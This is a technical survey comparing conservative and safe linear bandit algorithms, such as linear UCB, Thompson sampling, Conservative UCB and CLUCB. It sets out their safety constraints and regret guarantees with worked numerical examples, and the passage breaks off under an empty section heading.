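# Conservative and Safe Linear Bandits: The Methods and Their Regret Guarantees Compared

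## Linear bandits, regret and confidence sets

In a linear bandit, a learner repeatedly picks an action described by a list of numerical features and receives a noisy reward whose average is a linear function of those features. The learner does not know the function's coefficients and has to learn them from the rewards while collecting as much reward as it can. Researchers apply the model to online advertising, clinical trials and the management of electricity demand, where a bad choice can do harm that later good choices do not undo. To limit such harm, conservative bandits keep reward above a fixed fraction of the reward an existing policy would collect, and safe linear bandits keep every action within limits that the learner does not know in advance. Most of these methods restrict an ordinary linear bandit algorithm, so this report describes the ordinary algorithm first.

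### The model

An action is a vector x of d numbers. In round t the learner plays x_t from a set of available actions and observes

y_t = ⟨x_t, θ*⟩ + η_t,

where ⟨ , ⟩ is the inner product, θ* is a fixed unknown vector and η_t is noise. The theory assumes that the noise is R-sub-Gaussian: given everything that has happened so far, the expectation of exp(sη_t) is at most exp(s²R²/2) for every real number s. This forces the noise to have mean zero and variance at most R². Normal noise with standard deviation R qualifies, and so does any zero-mean noise that stays inside an interval of length 2R. Two more constants bound the geometry: θ* has length at most S, and every action has length at most L.

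The measure of performance is the regret over T rounds,

Regret(T) = Σ_t (⟨x*, θ*⟩ − ⟨x_t, θ*⟩),

where x* is the best action. Its strict name is pseudo-regret, because the noise terms do not enter and the learner pays nothing for bad luck.

Suppose d = 2, the actions are all vectors of length at most 1, and θ* = (0.8, 0.6). The best action is (0.8, 0.6), with expected reward 1. The action (1, 0) has expected reward 0.8 and adds 0.2 to the regret each time it is played, while (−0.8, −0.6) has expected reward −1 and adds 2. A learner that always plays (1, 0) has regret 0.2T after T rounds. At a minimum, an algorithm's regret should grow more slowly than T, so that its average regret per round goes to zero.

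### The confidence ellipsoid

The learner estimates θ* by regularised least squares. Before round t it picks the θ that minimises the sum of squared prediction errors so far plus a penalty λ‖θ‖², with λ > 0. The solution is

V_t = λI + Σ_{s<t} x_s x_sᵀ,  θ̂_t = V_t⁻¹ Σ_{s<t} y_s x_s.

The matrix V_t measures how much data the learner has gathered in each direction. For a unit vector u, this amount is uᵀV_t u, which equals λ plus the sum of ⟨u, x_s⟩² over past rounds.

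Substituting the model for y_s splits the estimation error into noise and bias:

θ̂_t − θ* = V_t⁻¹ Z_t − λV_t⁻¹θ*,  with Z_t = Σ_{s<t} η_s x_s.

The bias is easy to bound. The noise is harder, because the learner chose each x_s in the light of earlier noise, and ordinary regression intervals assume that it did not. Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári (2011), in *Improved Algorithms for Linear Stochastic Bandits*, list several earlier papers that went wrong on exactly this point. Their own argument starts from a fixed vector u and the quantity exp(⟨u, Z_t⟩/R − ½ Σ_{s<t} ⟨u, x_s⟩²), whose expectation is at most 1 however the learner chooses its actions. Averaging over a normally distributed u gives a closed formula in Z_t and the determinant of V_t. Markov's inequality and a stopping-time argument then show that, with probability at least 1 − δ and in all rounds at once,

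Z_tᵀ V_t⁻¹ Z_t ≤ 2R² log( √(det V_t / det λI) / δ ).

The determinant is at most (λ + tL²/d)^d. Putting this in, adding the bias and simplifying (for d ≥ 2) gives the confidence ellipsoid: the set of all θ with

√((θ − θ̂_t)ᵀ V_t (θ − θ̂_t)) ≤ β_t,  β_t = R√(d log((1 + tL²/λ)/δ)) + √λ S.

With probability at least 1 − δ, θ* lies in this set in every round. A method that checks the safety of its actions against the ellipsoid is therefore right over the whole run with at least that probability, and needs no further correction for repeated checks.

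### How uncertain a single action is

Safety questions concern the reward of an action more than θ* itself. Write w_t(x) = √(xᵀ V_t⁻¹ x) for the norm of x under V_t inverse. The inner product of x with θ̂_t − θ* equals the inner product of V_t^(−1/2) x with V_t^(1/2)(θ̂_t − θ*). The first of these vectors has length w_t(x) and the second has length at most β_t, so the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

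|⟨x, θ̂_t⟩ − ⟨x, θ*⟩| ≤ β_t w_t(x).

Some parameter in the ellipsoid attains each end of this interval, so the highest plausible reward for x is ⟨x, θ̂_t⟩ + β_t w_t(x) and the lowest is ⟨x, θ̂_t⟩ − β_t w_t(x).

In the earlier example, with R = 0.1, S = L = λ = 1 and δ = 0.01, suppose the learner has played (1, 0) for 99 rounds. Then V_100 is diagonal with entries 100 and 1, and β_100 is about 1.43. The learner knows the reward of (1, 0) to within 0.14. For (0, 1) the margin is 1.43, which is uninformative because every reward lies between −1 and 1. More generally, Abeille and Lazaric (2016) note in *Linear Thompson Sampling Revisited* that repeating one action gives an accurate estimate of θ* along that action but leaves the other directions poorly estimated.

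The smallest eigenvalue of V_t, written λ_min(V_t), summarises this in one number. For every x,

w_t(x) ≤ ‖x‖ / √λ_min(V_t),

with equality when x points along the corresponding eigenvector, the direction the learner knows worst. In the example λ_min is still 1 after 99 rounds, exactly where it started. Had the learner played 99 random unit vectors instead, V_100 would have come out near 50.5 times the identity, and the margin for every unit action would be about 0.2. Random play is expensive in regret, but it raises λ_min in proportion to the number of rounds. Several safe algorithms buy their first guarantees this way.

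### Linear UCB

Linear UCB (for "upper confidence bound"), which Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues call OFUL, applies optimism to the ellipsoid. Each round runs as follows.

1. Compute θ̂_t, V_t and β_t from the data so far.
2. Over all available actions x and all θ in the ellipsoid, find the pair (x_t, θ̃_t) with the largest ⟨x, θ⟩. Equivalently, let x_t maximise ⟨x, θ̂_t⟩ + β_t w_t(x).
3. Play x_t, observe y_t and update.

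Step 2 can choose an action because its estimated reward is high or because its uncertainty is large. If the uncertainty made the action look better than it is, playing it shrinks that uncertainty. The joint maximisation can take a lot of computation, so Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues also give a version that recomputes θ̃_t only when det V_t has grown by a constant factor, which happens about log T times. In their two-dimensional simulation of 10,000 rounds, this version had similar regret with about 350 times less computation.

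The regret proof is short, and nearly every proof for a constrained method is a repair of it. Suppose θ* lies in the ellipsoid throughout. Then (x*, θ*) was one of the candidates in step 2, so ⟨x_t, θ̃_t⟩ is at least ⟨x*, θ*⟩. Hence

⟨x*, θ*⟩ − ⟨x_t, θ*⟩ ≤ ⟨x_t, θ̃_t − θ*⟩ ≤ 2β_t w_t(x_t),

because θ̃_t and θ* each lie within β_t of the centre. The unknown x* has dropped out, and the regret of a round depends only on how uncertain the learner was about the action it played. This step needs x* to be available. A safety rule can exclude x* while the learner is still unsure of it, as Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis (2019), in *Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints*, point out, and then the inequality fails.

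It remains to add up the uncertainties, which is the job of the elliptical potential lemma. Playing x_t multiplies the determinant of V_t by exactly 1 + w_t(x_t)². Taking logarithms and summing over rounds gives

Σ_t log(1 + w_t(x_t)²) = log(det V_{T+1} / det λI) ≤ d log(1 + TL²/(λd)).

Since min(1, a) ≤ 2 log(1 + a) for every a ≥ 0, it follows that

Σ_t min(1, w_t(x_t)²) ≤ 2d log(1 + TL²/(λd)).

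So the learner cannot keep playing actions it is unsure about: the total squared uncertainty grows only like log T. If rewards lie in [−1, 1] and β_t ≥ 1, a last use of Cauchy–Schwarz, this time across rounds, yields

Regret(T) ≤ β_T √(8Td log(1 + TL²/(λd))).

As β_T is of order √(d log T), the whole is of order d√T log T. (The regret theorem as printed has L inside its logarithms where the lemma gives L². With L = 1 nothing changes.)

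In the running example, the regret bound is about 113 for T = 100, 1,780 for T = 10,000 and 23,300 for T = 1,000,000, or about 1.13, 0.18 and 0.023 per round. Choosing unit vectors at random would give an average regret of 1 per round, so at 100 rounds the bound does not guarantee any improvement over random choice.

### Linear Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling replaces the optimistic search with a random draw. In its original Bayesian form the learner samples a parameter from its posterior distribution and acts as if the sample were true. The version that constrained methods build on keeps the least-squares machinery:

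1. Compute θ̂_t, V_t and β_t as before.
2. Draw a random vector ζ_t, for instance from a standard normal distribution, and set θ̃_t = θ̂_t + β_t V_t^(−1/2) ζ_t.
3. Play the action that maximises ⟨x, θ̃_t⟩, observe y_t and update.

Step 3 maximises a linear function, which is usually much easier than linear UCB's joint problem, but the regret bound is worse. Agrawal and Goyal (2012), in *Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandits with Linear Payoffs*, proved a rate of d^(3/2)√T up to logarithms, a factor √d worse than linear UCB. Abeille and Lazaric explain where the factor comes from. Their proof needs the sample to be optimistic with at least a constant probability, so that optimistic rounds, which explore usefully, are never far apart. This requires ζ_t to reach length 1 in any given direction reasonably often, and a random vector in d dimensions that does so has a total length of about √d.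 The samples therefore spread over an ellipsoid √d times wider than the confidence ellipsoid, and the regret bound grows by the same factor.

Whether the algorithm needs that much randomness depends on the action set. Hamidi and Bayati (2020), in *On Frequentist Regret of Linear Thompson Sampling*, built examples in which the true noise or prior differs from the assumed one, and the version without the extra width has regret proportional to T for a time exponential in d. Abeille, Janz and Pike-Burke (2025), in *When and why randomised exploration works (in linear bandits)*, proved that unmodified Thompson sampling attains d√T log T regret when the action set is smooth and strongly convex, as a ball is. Their theorem no longer covers a ball once a linear safety limit cuts it, because the cut leaves a flat face and sharp edges. For general action sets, d^(3/2)√T log T is still the best known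 rate, and Jaiswal, Pati and colleagues (2026), in *Posterior Tempering Explains Variance Inflation in Linear and Generalized Linear Thompson Sampling*, recover it by flattening the posterior.

These bounds are frequentist, meaning that they hold for each fixed θ*. Bayesian analyses give Thompson sampling the better rate d√T, but only on average over parameters drawn from an assumed prior. An average guarantee is of little use when the limit has to hold for the one θ* the learner faces.

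### What no algorithm can beat

Rusmevichientong and Tsitsiklis (2008), in *Linearly Parameterized Bandits*, showed that regret of order √T is unavoidable. When the actions form the unit sphere in d ≥ 2 dimensions and the noise is standard normal, for every algorithm and every T ≥ d² there is a θ* for which the expected regret is at least 0.006 d√T. Linear UCB is therefore within a logarithmic factor of the best possible rate, and if a constrained method reaches d√T log T, its constraint has not worsened the rate.

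The constants in the two bounds differ greatly. For d = 2 and T = 10,000, the lower bound is 1.2, while the upper bound above, with R increased to 1, is about 7,300. Two algorithms with the same rate can perform very differently over any horizon a user cares about. The √T rate is also a worst case over θ*. When the set of actions is finite and the best action's expected reward exceeds the second best's by a fixed margin, the regret of linear UCB grows only as a power of log T.

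### Why both algorithms play bad actions early

A regret bound limits total regret but not how it is spread across rounds. In the example, the bound allows the maximum loss of 2 in each of the first 15 rounds and in several hundred later rounds of a 10,000-round run. Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2016) argue in *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* that linear bandit algorithms need constraints because they have no guarantee on performance during the run, least of all at the start, when they explore most.

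The example shows how low the reward can fall, even after many rounds of data. Suppose a company has played (1, 0) for 99 rounds, at an expected reward of 0.8, and now switches to linear UCB. Ignoring noise, θ̂_100 is (0.79, 0). Two actions, (0.49, 0.87) and (0.49, −0.87), tie for the highest optimistic score because the past rounds gave no information about the second coordinate. One of them earns 0.91 and the other earns −0.13. Thompson sampling with normal draws and the same β_t is not safe either, since in that round it earns less than 0.8 with probability about 0.54 and less than zero with probability about 0.23.

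Both algorithms are working as intended, since regret stays at 0.2 a round forever unless the second coordinate is tried. But Moradipari, Thrampoulidis and Alizadeh (2020), in *Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits*, are right that neither can be used unchanged in a setting with a floor on reward, because neither uses the bottom of the interval, ⟨x, θ̂_t⟩ − β_t w_t(x), to choose an action. This lower bound is 0.65 for (1, 0) and −0.86 for both of the actions that linear UCB prefers.

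## Stating the safety requirement

Two methods with the same regret bound can protect against quite different things, so a user has to decide what the protection should cover before choosing between them. The comparison below uses a small problem from a simulation by Moradipari and colleagues. The actions are all vectors of length at most 1 in the plane, and θ* is (0.5, 0.4). The baseline always plays (0.6, 0.5), which earns 0.5 a round. The best action points along θ*, at about (0.78, 0.62), and earns about 0.640. With a conservatism level of α = 0.2, the learner may give up a fifth of the baseline reward, so the floor is 0.4. As before, R = 0.1 and S = L = λ = 1.

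### The running total or every round

Kazerouni and colleagues put the floor under the running total. If r_i is the baseline's expected reward in round i, their cumulative constraint, which their algorithm CLUCB enforces, is

Σ_{i≤t} ⟨x_i, θ*⟩ ≥ (1 − α) Σ_{i≤t} r_i  for every t from 1 to T.

Because this has to hold at every t, the learner cannot lose heavily at first and catch up later. It can still save first and lose heavily afterwards. A stage-wise constraint, the kind that the algorithms SEGE and SCLTS enforce, rules that out too:

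⟨x_t, θ*⟩ ≥ (1 − α) r_t  for every t.

Khezeli and Bitar (2020), in *Safe Linear Stochastic Bandits*, relate the two for a baseline with a constant reward r. They allow the learner a small risk δ_t of missing the floor in round t:

P( ⟨x_t, θ*⟩ ≥ (1 − α) r ) ≥ 1 − δ_t.

The probability of missing the floor in at least one round is at most δ_1 + δ_2 + …. If that sum is at most δ, then with probability at least 1 − δ every round meets the floor, and adding up the first t inequalities gives the cumulative constraint for every t. The risks δ_t therefore have to shrink over time. Setting δ_t = 6δ/(π²t²) makes them sum to exactly δ, whereas a fixed risk of 1% a round would allow ten misses on average in 1,000 rounds. A method that checks its actions against the confidence ellipsoid doesn't need a schedule, because the ellipsoid's guarantee covers the whole run.

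Meeting the stage-wise constraint guarantees meeting the cumulative one, but the reverse is not true, although Khezeli and Bitar call the cumulative constraint a special case of the stage-wise one. Each baseline round in the example earns 0.1 more than the floor requires. After 100 such rounds the learner has a surplus of 10, enough to offset 25 rounds with zero reward, since the total is then 50, exactly 0.4 × 125. All 25 of those rounds break the stage-wise floor. *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (2020) similarly describes baseline play as a way to "build a conservative budget". The budget has no cap, so 10,000 baseline rounds would offset 2,500 rounds with zero reward.

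An aggregate constraint may be acceptable for a company that lets a new algorithm handle part of its traffic, because the company cares about the total. In a clinical trial, each round is a different patient, and good results for the first 100 don't help the next 25. *Doubly-Optimistic Play for Safe Linear Bandits* (Chen, Gangrade and Saligrama, 2022) objects to aggregate constraints in safety-critical settings for this reason. A constraint on the total over a sliding window of recent rounds (*Linear Bandits under Exact Sliding-Window Constraints*, 2026) falls between an aggregate constraint and a per-round one. Bandits with knapsacks are a different problem, in which each action uses a random amount of a fixed budget and the run ends when the budget runs out. The budget limits total consumption but not the amount any single action uses.

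Both floors are fractions of the baseline reward, so they depend on where zero lies on the reward scale. If the baseline earned −0.5, the floor would be −0.4 and the baseline would fall below it, which is why Kazerouni and colleagues and Moradipari and colleagues assume a positive baseline reward. Adding 1 to every reward in the example would raise the permitted loss from 0.1 to 0.3 a round, even though the differences between the actions' rewards would stay the same. Where the zero is arbitrary, it is better to fix a threshold b directly, as Khezeli and Bitar's general definition does. The learner may then lose up to b_0 − b in a round, where b_0 is a known lower bound on the baseline's reward.

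### A floor on reward or a limit on cost

A floor on reward cannot express every danger. A drug may work well and still have intolerable side effects. The safe linear bandit, as Hutchinson, Turan and Alizadeh (2023) define it in *Directional Optimism for Safe Linear Bandits*, therefore adds an uncertain constraint that the learner's actions must satisfy in all rounds. In the usual form each action has an expected cost, linear in x with an unknown vector μ*, and the requirement is

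⟨x_t, μ*⟩ ≤ τ  for every t,

where the learner knows the limit τ.

Suppose the example has such a limit instead of the floor. The cost is the first coordinate of the action, so μ* = (1, 0), which the learner does not know, and τ = 0.5. The action (0.78, 0.62) has a cost of 0.78, which is over the limit, so the best allowed action becomes (0.5, 0.866), with a reward of about 0.596. The old baseline has a cost of 0.6 and is also over the limit, so the learner needs another known safe action, such as the origin, which has zero cost and zero reward. The limit lowers the best possible reward by 0.044 a round, but this loss does not count as regret, because regret compares the learner with the best *allowed* action. Regret figures under different requirements are therefore not directly comparable.

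The limit has also moved the best action to the edge of the safe region, and this matters more for learning than the lost reward does. Under a reward floor the same quantity is both the objective and the thing constrained, so the best action clears the floor by

⟨x*, θ*⟩ − (1 − α) r = (⟨x*, θ*⟩ − r) + αr.

In the example, that is 0.140 + 0.1 = 0.240, and it is never less than αr. The lowest plausible reward of x* is at least 0.640 − 2β_t w_t(x*), so the learner can certify x* once β_t w_t(x*) falls to 0.12. With β_t near 1.5, a smallest eigenvalue λ_min(V_t) of about 160 guarantees that it has fallen this far. Whenever x* is in the estimated safe set, the optimism step in the linear UCB proof works as it does without a constraint.

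A separate limit may leave no such margin. In the example, the safety gap Δ = τ − ⟨x*, μ*⟩, which Amani and colleagues introduced into the regret analysis, is zero. As long as the confidence ellipsoid for the cost contains μ*, the highest plausible cost of the best action, (0.5, 0.866), is at least its true cost of 0.5, which equals the limit, and normally exceeds it while any uncertainty remains. The learner can play actions closer and closer to the best one, but it cannot expect to certify that the best one is safe.

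On a convex action set this is the normal case. If the best allowed action had room to spare and some forbidden action earned more, a short step towards the forbidden action would stay within the limit and earn more than the best allowed action, which is a contradiction. So Δ can be positive only if no forbidden action earns more, as would happen in the example if the limit were 0.9. On convex sets, a guarantee that assumes Δ > 0 therefore applies only when the limit leaves the best achievable reward unchanged.

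Moradipari and colleagues also treat a floor on a quantity other than reward, ⟨x_t, μ*⟩ ≥ (1 − α) q_t, where q_t is the baseline's value of that quantity. They assume that the highest-reward action does at least as well as the baseline on this quantity, so that action still exceeds the floor by at least αq_t. The assumption is plausible when both quantities measure the same benefit, but much less so when one measures benefit and the other tolerability, since the strongest treatment is often the hardest to tolerate.

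### The average, the action or the outcome

Most methods for separate limits promise that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected cost of the played action stays within τ in every round. Pacchiano, Ghavamzadeh and Bartlett (2024), in *Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints*, also study a weaker promise. In each round the learner chooses a probability distribution π_t over actions, and only its average has to meet the limit:

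E_{x∼π_t} ⟨x, μ*⟩ ≤ τ  for every t.

Suppose the origin and (0.78, 0.62) were the only two actions. Under the stronger promise, the learner could play only the origin, and its reward would be zero. Under the weaker one, it could play the other action with probability 0.64, for an average cost of 0.5 and an average reward of 0.41, but it would exceed the limit in 64% of rounds. On the full disc, randomizing between actions has no advantage, because the average of several actions is itself an available action with the same expected cost and reward.

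The weaker requirement matters most for a finite list of actions that share no features. Playing the safe action then gives no information about the others, so the stronger requirement makes learning impossible, as Pacchiano and colleagues point out. If costs are bounded, the weaker requirement allows the learner to try an unknown action with a small probability.

Both promises concern expected cost, and what actually happens can be worse. At (0.5, 0.866) the expected cost equals the limit, so with symmetric noise about half of all outcomes exceed it. Dragazis and Pacchiano (2026), in *Safety by Design*, constrain the realised cost C_t instead, by requiring

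P(C_t ≤ τ) ≥ 1 − δ.

In their model the learner picks a dose for each patient, and a higher dose scales up both the expected cost and the noise. If the noise is R-sub-Gaussian whatever the action, as in the running example, it is enough that

⟨x_t, μ*⟩ + R√(2 log(1/δ)) ≤ τ.

For R = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the extra term is 0.30, which lowers the limit on expected cost from 0.5 to about 0.20 and the best reward from 0.596 to about 0.49. That is a large loss of reward for a rule that still allows a 1% chance of a bad outcome in each round. The rule makes sense where a single toxic dose can cause the harm, but much less sense where harm builds up over many rounds.

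### What the learner observes

A reward floor requires no measurements beyond the rewards, because every reward gives information about θ*. A separate cost may or may not be measured. If it is, the learner observes ⟨x_t, μ*⟩ plus noise after each round and builds a second confidence ellipsoid for μ*. The matrix V_t depends only on the actions played, so any direction explored well for reward is also explored well for cost.

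Amani and colleagues study the case where the learner does not measure the cost and has to infer it from the rewards. The cost is ⟨Bx_t, θ*⟩ for a known matrix B. The running example fits this form if B has a 2 in its top-left corner and zeros elsewhere, since the cost is then 2 × 0.5 times the first coordinate of x_t. The margin of error on the cost of x is β_t w_t(Bx), which depends on how well the learner has explored the direction Bx, and this can differ from the direction x. If B swapped the two coordinates, the cost of (1, 0) would be the second coordinate of θ*, and the learner could play (1, 0) forever without learning its cost.

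For a floor, the user must also decide whether to treat the baseline's reward as known. A company with years of records can usually do so. As Kazerouni and colleagues note, this does not amount to knowing θ*, because the records cover only the actions that the baseline chose. If the baseline reward is uncertain, Moradipari and colleagues compare the worst case for the new action with the best case for the baseline:

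min_{θ∈E_t} ⟨x, θ⟩ ≥ (1 − α) max_{θ∈E_t} ⟨x_b, θ⟩,

where E_t is the confidence ellipsoid and x_b the baseline action. If the learner knows the baseline reward only as 0.5 ± 0.05, the floor rises from 0.4 to 0.44. At 0.5 ± 0.1 it rises to 0.48, and the baseline, with a worst case of 0.4, fails its own test. The test is stricter than safety demands, because it uses different parameters on the two sides. Requiring ⟨x − (1 − α)x_b, θ⟩ ≥ 0 for every θ in E_t would also guarantee the floor, and the baseline passes that whenever its worst-case reward is not negative.

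### Why the learner needs a safe action with slack

The learner has no data in the first round, so if it may never break the limit, its first action must already be known to be safe. Pacchiano and colleagues show that the action's exact reward and cost need not be known in advance, because the learner can estimate them by playing the action.

The safe action must also have slack, meaning that its cost c_0 is strictly below τ. Sridharan and Yoo (2024) show why in *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints*, using a case that also applies to the running example if the limit is changed from 0.5 to 0. The origin then meets the limit exactly. Any other action x would exceed it for some possible μ*, such as one pointing along x, so the learner can play only the origin. The origin's cost is zero whatever μ* is, so playing it gives no information and the learner must keep playing it. The best allowed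 action is (0, 1), which earns 0.4 per round, so the regret is 0.4T.

Sridharan and Yoo also prove a general version. Suppose the learner knows the exact cost of every action in its safe set but still cannot certify any action outside it. If every action in that set is worse than the best allowed action by at least c, then any algorithm that avoids violations has regret of at least cT.

Slack allows small steps away from the safe action x_0. Let the learner mix in a random vector u of length 1 and play (1 − ρ)x_0 + ρu. The cost of u is at most S, so the mixture is certain to be safe if

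ρ ≤ (τ − c_0)/(S − c_0).

With the original limit of 0.5 and the origin as x_0, ρ can be 0.5. With a limit of 0.05 it can only be 0.05, and since the information added to V_t grows with ρ², equally good estimates take 100 times as many rounds. Pacchiano and colleagues prove that no algorithm can entirely avoid the effect of a small slack. If the safe action earns r_0 and rewards lie between 0 and 1, then over a long enough run every algorithm has regret of at least (1 − r_0)/(21(τ − c_0)²) on some problem. For r_0 near zero, this bound is about 0.2 when the slack τ − c_0 is 0.5, 19 when it is 0.05, and 1,900 when it is 0.005. The mixtures must also be available as actions, so Pacchiano and colleagues' guarantee for played actions assumes that the action set contains the whole line segment from x_0 to every other action.

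The baseline exceeds a reward floor by αr, which provides slack. Some models with separate limits include a safe action by assumption. Dragazis and Pacchiano state that their method needs no prior knowledge of a safe action, but in their model a dose of zero always has zero cost. Amani and colleagues assume a positive limit and a convex action set containing the origin. Because S bounds the length of θ*, every action with ‖Bx‖ ≤ τ/S is then safe from the start. In the unmeasured version of the example, these are the actions whose first coordinate lies between −0.25 and 0.25.

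A user who knows of no such action has to tolerate some violations. Chen and colleagues require only that the total excess, Σ_t max(0, ⟨x_t, μ*⟩ − τ), grow more slowly than T. Each term is at least zero, so a very cautious round cannot offset a dangerous one. For constraints on running totals, *An Efficient Pessimistic-Optimistic Algorithm for Stochastic Linear Bandits with General Constraints* (2021) relies on a Slater condition, which requires some policy to keep its average cost strictly below the limit. A safe action whose cost is always below the limit by some fixed margin guarantees this condition, but the condition can also hold when no single action is safe in every round.

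## Keeping total reward above a baseline

When a constraint covers only the running total, the learner can build up a surplus of reward first and use it to explore later. In *Conservative Bandits*, Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016) turned this idea into an algorithm for K + 1 actions, or arms, that share no features and include the baseline. Kazerouni and colleagues then extended the method to linear bandits. Their guarantee has a similar form, but its constants are so large that the algorithm's actual behaviour has to be judged separately from the bound.

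### The reward budget

Let the baseline earn r a round on average. The budget after t rounds is

Z_t = Σ_{s≤t} (expected reward in round s) − (1 − α) r t,

and the cumulative constraint holds as long as Z_t never falls below zero. Each baseline round adds αr to the budget. An arm that earns less than the floor of (1 − α)r reduces it, and any better arm increases it.

The simplest method, which Wu and colleagues call BudgetFirst, builds the whole budget at the start. If an ordinary UCB algorithm has a regret of at most W over T rounds, it can never fall more than W behind the baseline. The learner can therefore play the baseline until its budget reaches W and run UCB from then on. Reaching W takes W/(αr) rounds, and if the best arm beats the baseline by Δ_0, those rounds add WΔ_0/(αr) to the regret. With α = 0.1, r = 0.5 and Δ_0 = 0.1, the added regret is 2W, so the constraint triples the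 regret bound at every horizon.

The better algorithm, Conservative UCB, plays the baseline arm only when the reward constraint requires it. For an arm played s times, it uses a confidence interval of half-width √(ψ(s)/s), where ψ(s) = 2 log(Ks³/δ). This width is for 1-sub-Gaussian noise and mean rewards between 0 and 1. Each round runs as follows.

1. Find the arm with the highest upper confidence limit, as UCB would.
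2. Add up the lower confidence limits of all past plays and of this arm, counting r for each baseline play.
3. If the sum is at least (1 − α)rt, play the arm. Otherwise play the baseline.

Step 2 values past plays at the *current* lower limits, so the certified budget can rise when an estimate improves, even if the learner has not played the baseline in the meantime.

Much of the saving covers uncertainty rather than real losses. In the problem Wu and colleagues used to test the algorithm, the baseline earns 0.5, one arm earns 0.6 and three arms earn 0.4. With α = 0.1, the floor is 0.45 per round. Let δ = 0.0001, and suppose the learner has played the best arm 800 times and seen an average of exactly 0.6. The arm has earned 480, well above the floor of 360 for 800 rounds. But its lower limit is still only about 0.32, so step 2 counts about 259 for those plays, and the learner needs about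 2,030 baseline rounds to make up the shortfall.

### The bound for separate arms

Write Δ_i for the amount by which arm i falls short of the best arm, with Δ_0 for the baseline. (These are gaps in reward and have nothing to do with the safety gap Δ.) With probability at least 1 − δ, Conservative UCB keeps the constraint in every round and has regret of at most

Σ_{i≥1, Δ_i>0} (4ψ/Δ_i + Δ_i) + (Δ_0/(αr)) · [ 2(K + 1) + 8ψ Σ_{i≥1} 1/max(Δ_i, Δ_0 − Δ_i) ],

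where ψ = ψ(T). The first sum is the usual regret of UCB, and the rest is the cost of safety. (The printed theorem has 6 in place of 8. Its proof assumes that a lower confidence limit lies at most one half-width below the true mean, but it can lie two below.)

The proof bounds how much of the certified budget each arm can use. An arm below the floor uses some on every play, but UCB stops playing it after about 4ψ/Δ_i² plays. An arm above the floor uses some only while its estimate is poor. After s plays, uncertainty accounts for a shortfall of order √(ψs), but the arm's real surplus is proportional to s and eventually exceeds it. In both cases the total is finite except for the logarithm in ψ, and dividing it by αr gives the number of baseline rounds needed to cover it.

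In the worst case over all gaps, the regret is of order √(KTψ) + Kψ/(αr). The constraint adds the second term, whereas BudgetFirst multiplies the regret. For the five-armed problem above, with δ = 1/T, the full bound is about 35,000 at T = 10,000, which is useless because regret over that many rounds cannot exceed 2,000. At T = 1,000,000 the bound is about 52,000, roughly half the regret of always playing the baseline. In Wu and colleagues' simulations, averaged over about 4,000 runs per point, Conservative UCB eventually did nearly as well as UCB.

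They also considered a fallback that plays the arm with the highest lower confidence limit when the test fails. This arm earns at least as much as the baseline whenever the confidence intervals hold, so it is the better choice in practice, but they argue that it improves the regret by at most a constant factor.

### How much of the cost is unavoidable

Wu and colleagues also prove a lower bound. Suppose that, whatever the other arms' rewards, an algorithm's expected total reward after T rounds is at least (1 − α)rT. Then, provided T is large enough and r is not too close to 0 or 1, there is some problem on which its expected regret is at least

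max( K/(51.5 αr), √(KT)/7.2 ).

The first term arises because the limit on losses restricts exploration. Suppose every other arm is worse than the baseline by a small amount D. The constraint allows a total expected loss of αrT. Detecting that a particular arm is instead better than the baseline by D takes about 1/(4D²) plays of that arm. Any of the K arms could be the better one, so the algorithm has to test them all, which loses K/(4D) in total. If D = K/(4αrT), this loss equals αrT, the entire allowance. An algorithm that stays within the allowance therefore plays some arm too rarely, and if that arm is the better one, the algorithm loses D per round for most of the run. The total loss is about DT = K/(4αr), which has the same form as the bound.

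Conservative UCB is thus optimal in the worst case, up to the logarithmic factor. For the five-armed problem at T = 10,000 and α = 0.1, however, the two terms of the lower bound are only 1.6 and 28. The first exceeds the second only when α is below about 0.0056, so the bound here is the same as it would be without a constraint. It therefore gives no reason to think that safety must noticeably increase regret.

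The proof uses the constraint only at the final round, so checking the total only at the end would not improve the worst-case rate. A final-round check can still help a great deal in practice, because the learner can explore early and recover later. In Wu and colleagues' simulations, Unbalanced MOSS, which has only a final-round constraint, had much lower regret but broke the constraint in early rounds.

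### CLUCB round by round

A bandit with separate arms is a linear bandit in which each arm has its own coordinate. When arms share features, a single θ* determines all the rewards, so the learner can bound the total reward from below more tightly than by adding up a separate lower limit for each arm. CLUCB, the algorithm of Kazerouni and colleagues, uses this tighter bound in its test. It assumes that the learner knows the baseline's expected reward r_i in each round i, and it allows the set of available actions to change from round to round.

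The learner tracks z, the sum of the feature vectors of all optimistic actions it has played, and G, the total expected reward from its baseline rounds. In round t it does the following.

1. Find the optimistic action x′_t, exactly as in linear UCB.
2. Compute the lowest plausible total reward of this action and all earlier optimistic ones, min_{θ∈E_t} ⟨z + x′_t, θ⟩. This equals ⟨z + x′_t, θ̂_t⟩ − β_t w_t(z + x′_t).
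3. Add G and compare the result with (1 − α) Σ_{i≤t} r_i.
4. If the result is at least that large, play x′_t, observe the reward, add x′_t to z and update the confidence ellipsoid.
5. Otherwise play the baseline and add r_t to G. The ellipsoid stays as it was.

Step 2 uses one worst-case parameter for the whole sum. For instance, if the learner has played (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8), an error in the second coordinate of θ̂_t raises one estimated reward and lowers the other by the same amount, so the total doesn't change. Step 5 leaves the ellipsoid unchanged to simplify the proof. Kazerouni and colleagues note that the learner could also use the baseline's data.

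The method starts slowly, as the disc example from the previous section shows. There the baseline earns r = 0.5, α is 0.2 and the floor is 0.4. Before the learner has any data, E_1 contains every θ of length at most 1, so the lowest plausible reward of any unit action is −1. After n baseline rounds, the test is 0.5n − 1 ≥ 0.4(n + 1), which first holds at n = 14. Suppose the learner then plays (1, 0) in round 15 and observes its expected reward of 0.5. With δ = 0.01, one of the two next optimistic actions is (0.36, 0.93). The lowest plausible total for the two actions together is about −1.45, and the test fails until the learner has played nine more baseline rounds. The learner therefore needs 23 baseline rounds before it can play both actions, even though they earn 0.5 and 0.55, no less than the baseline.

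If θ* lies in the ellipsoid throughout, every action that passes the test keeps the true total above the floor. A baseline round does too, since it adds more than the floor requires. The ellipsoid's guarantee covers the whole run, so CLUCB's does as well. One conference reviewer of the paper by Kazerouni and colleagues instead read CLUCB's guarantee as holding separately in each round, which would offer little protection over 40,000 rounds.

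### Why the baseline rounds stop

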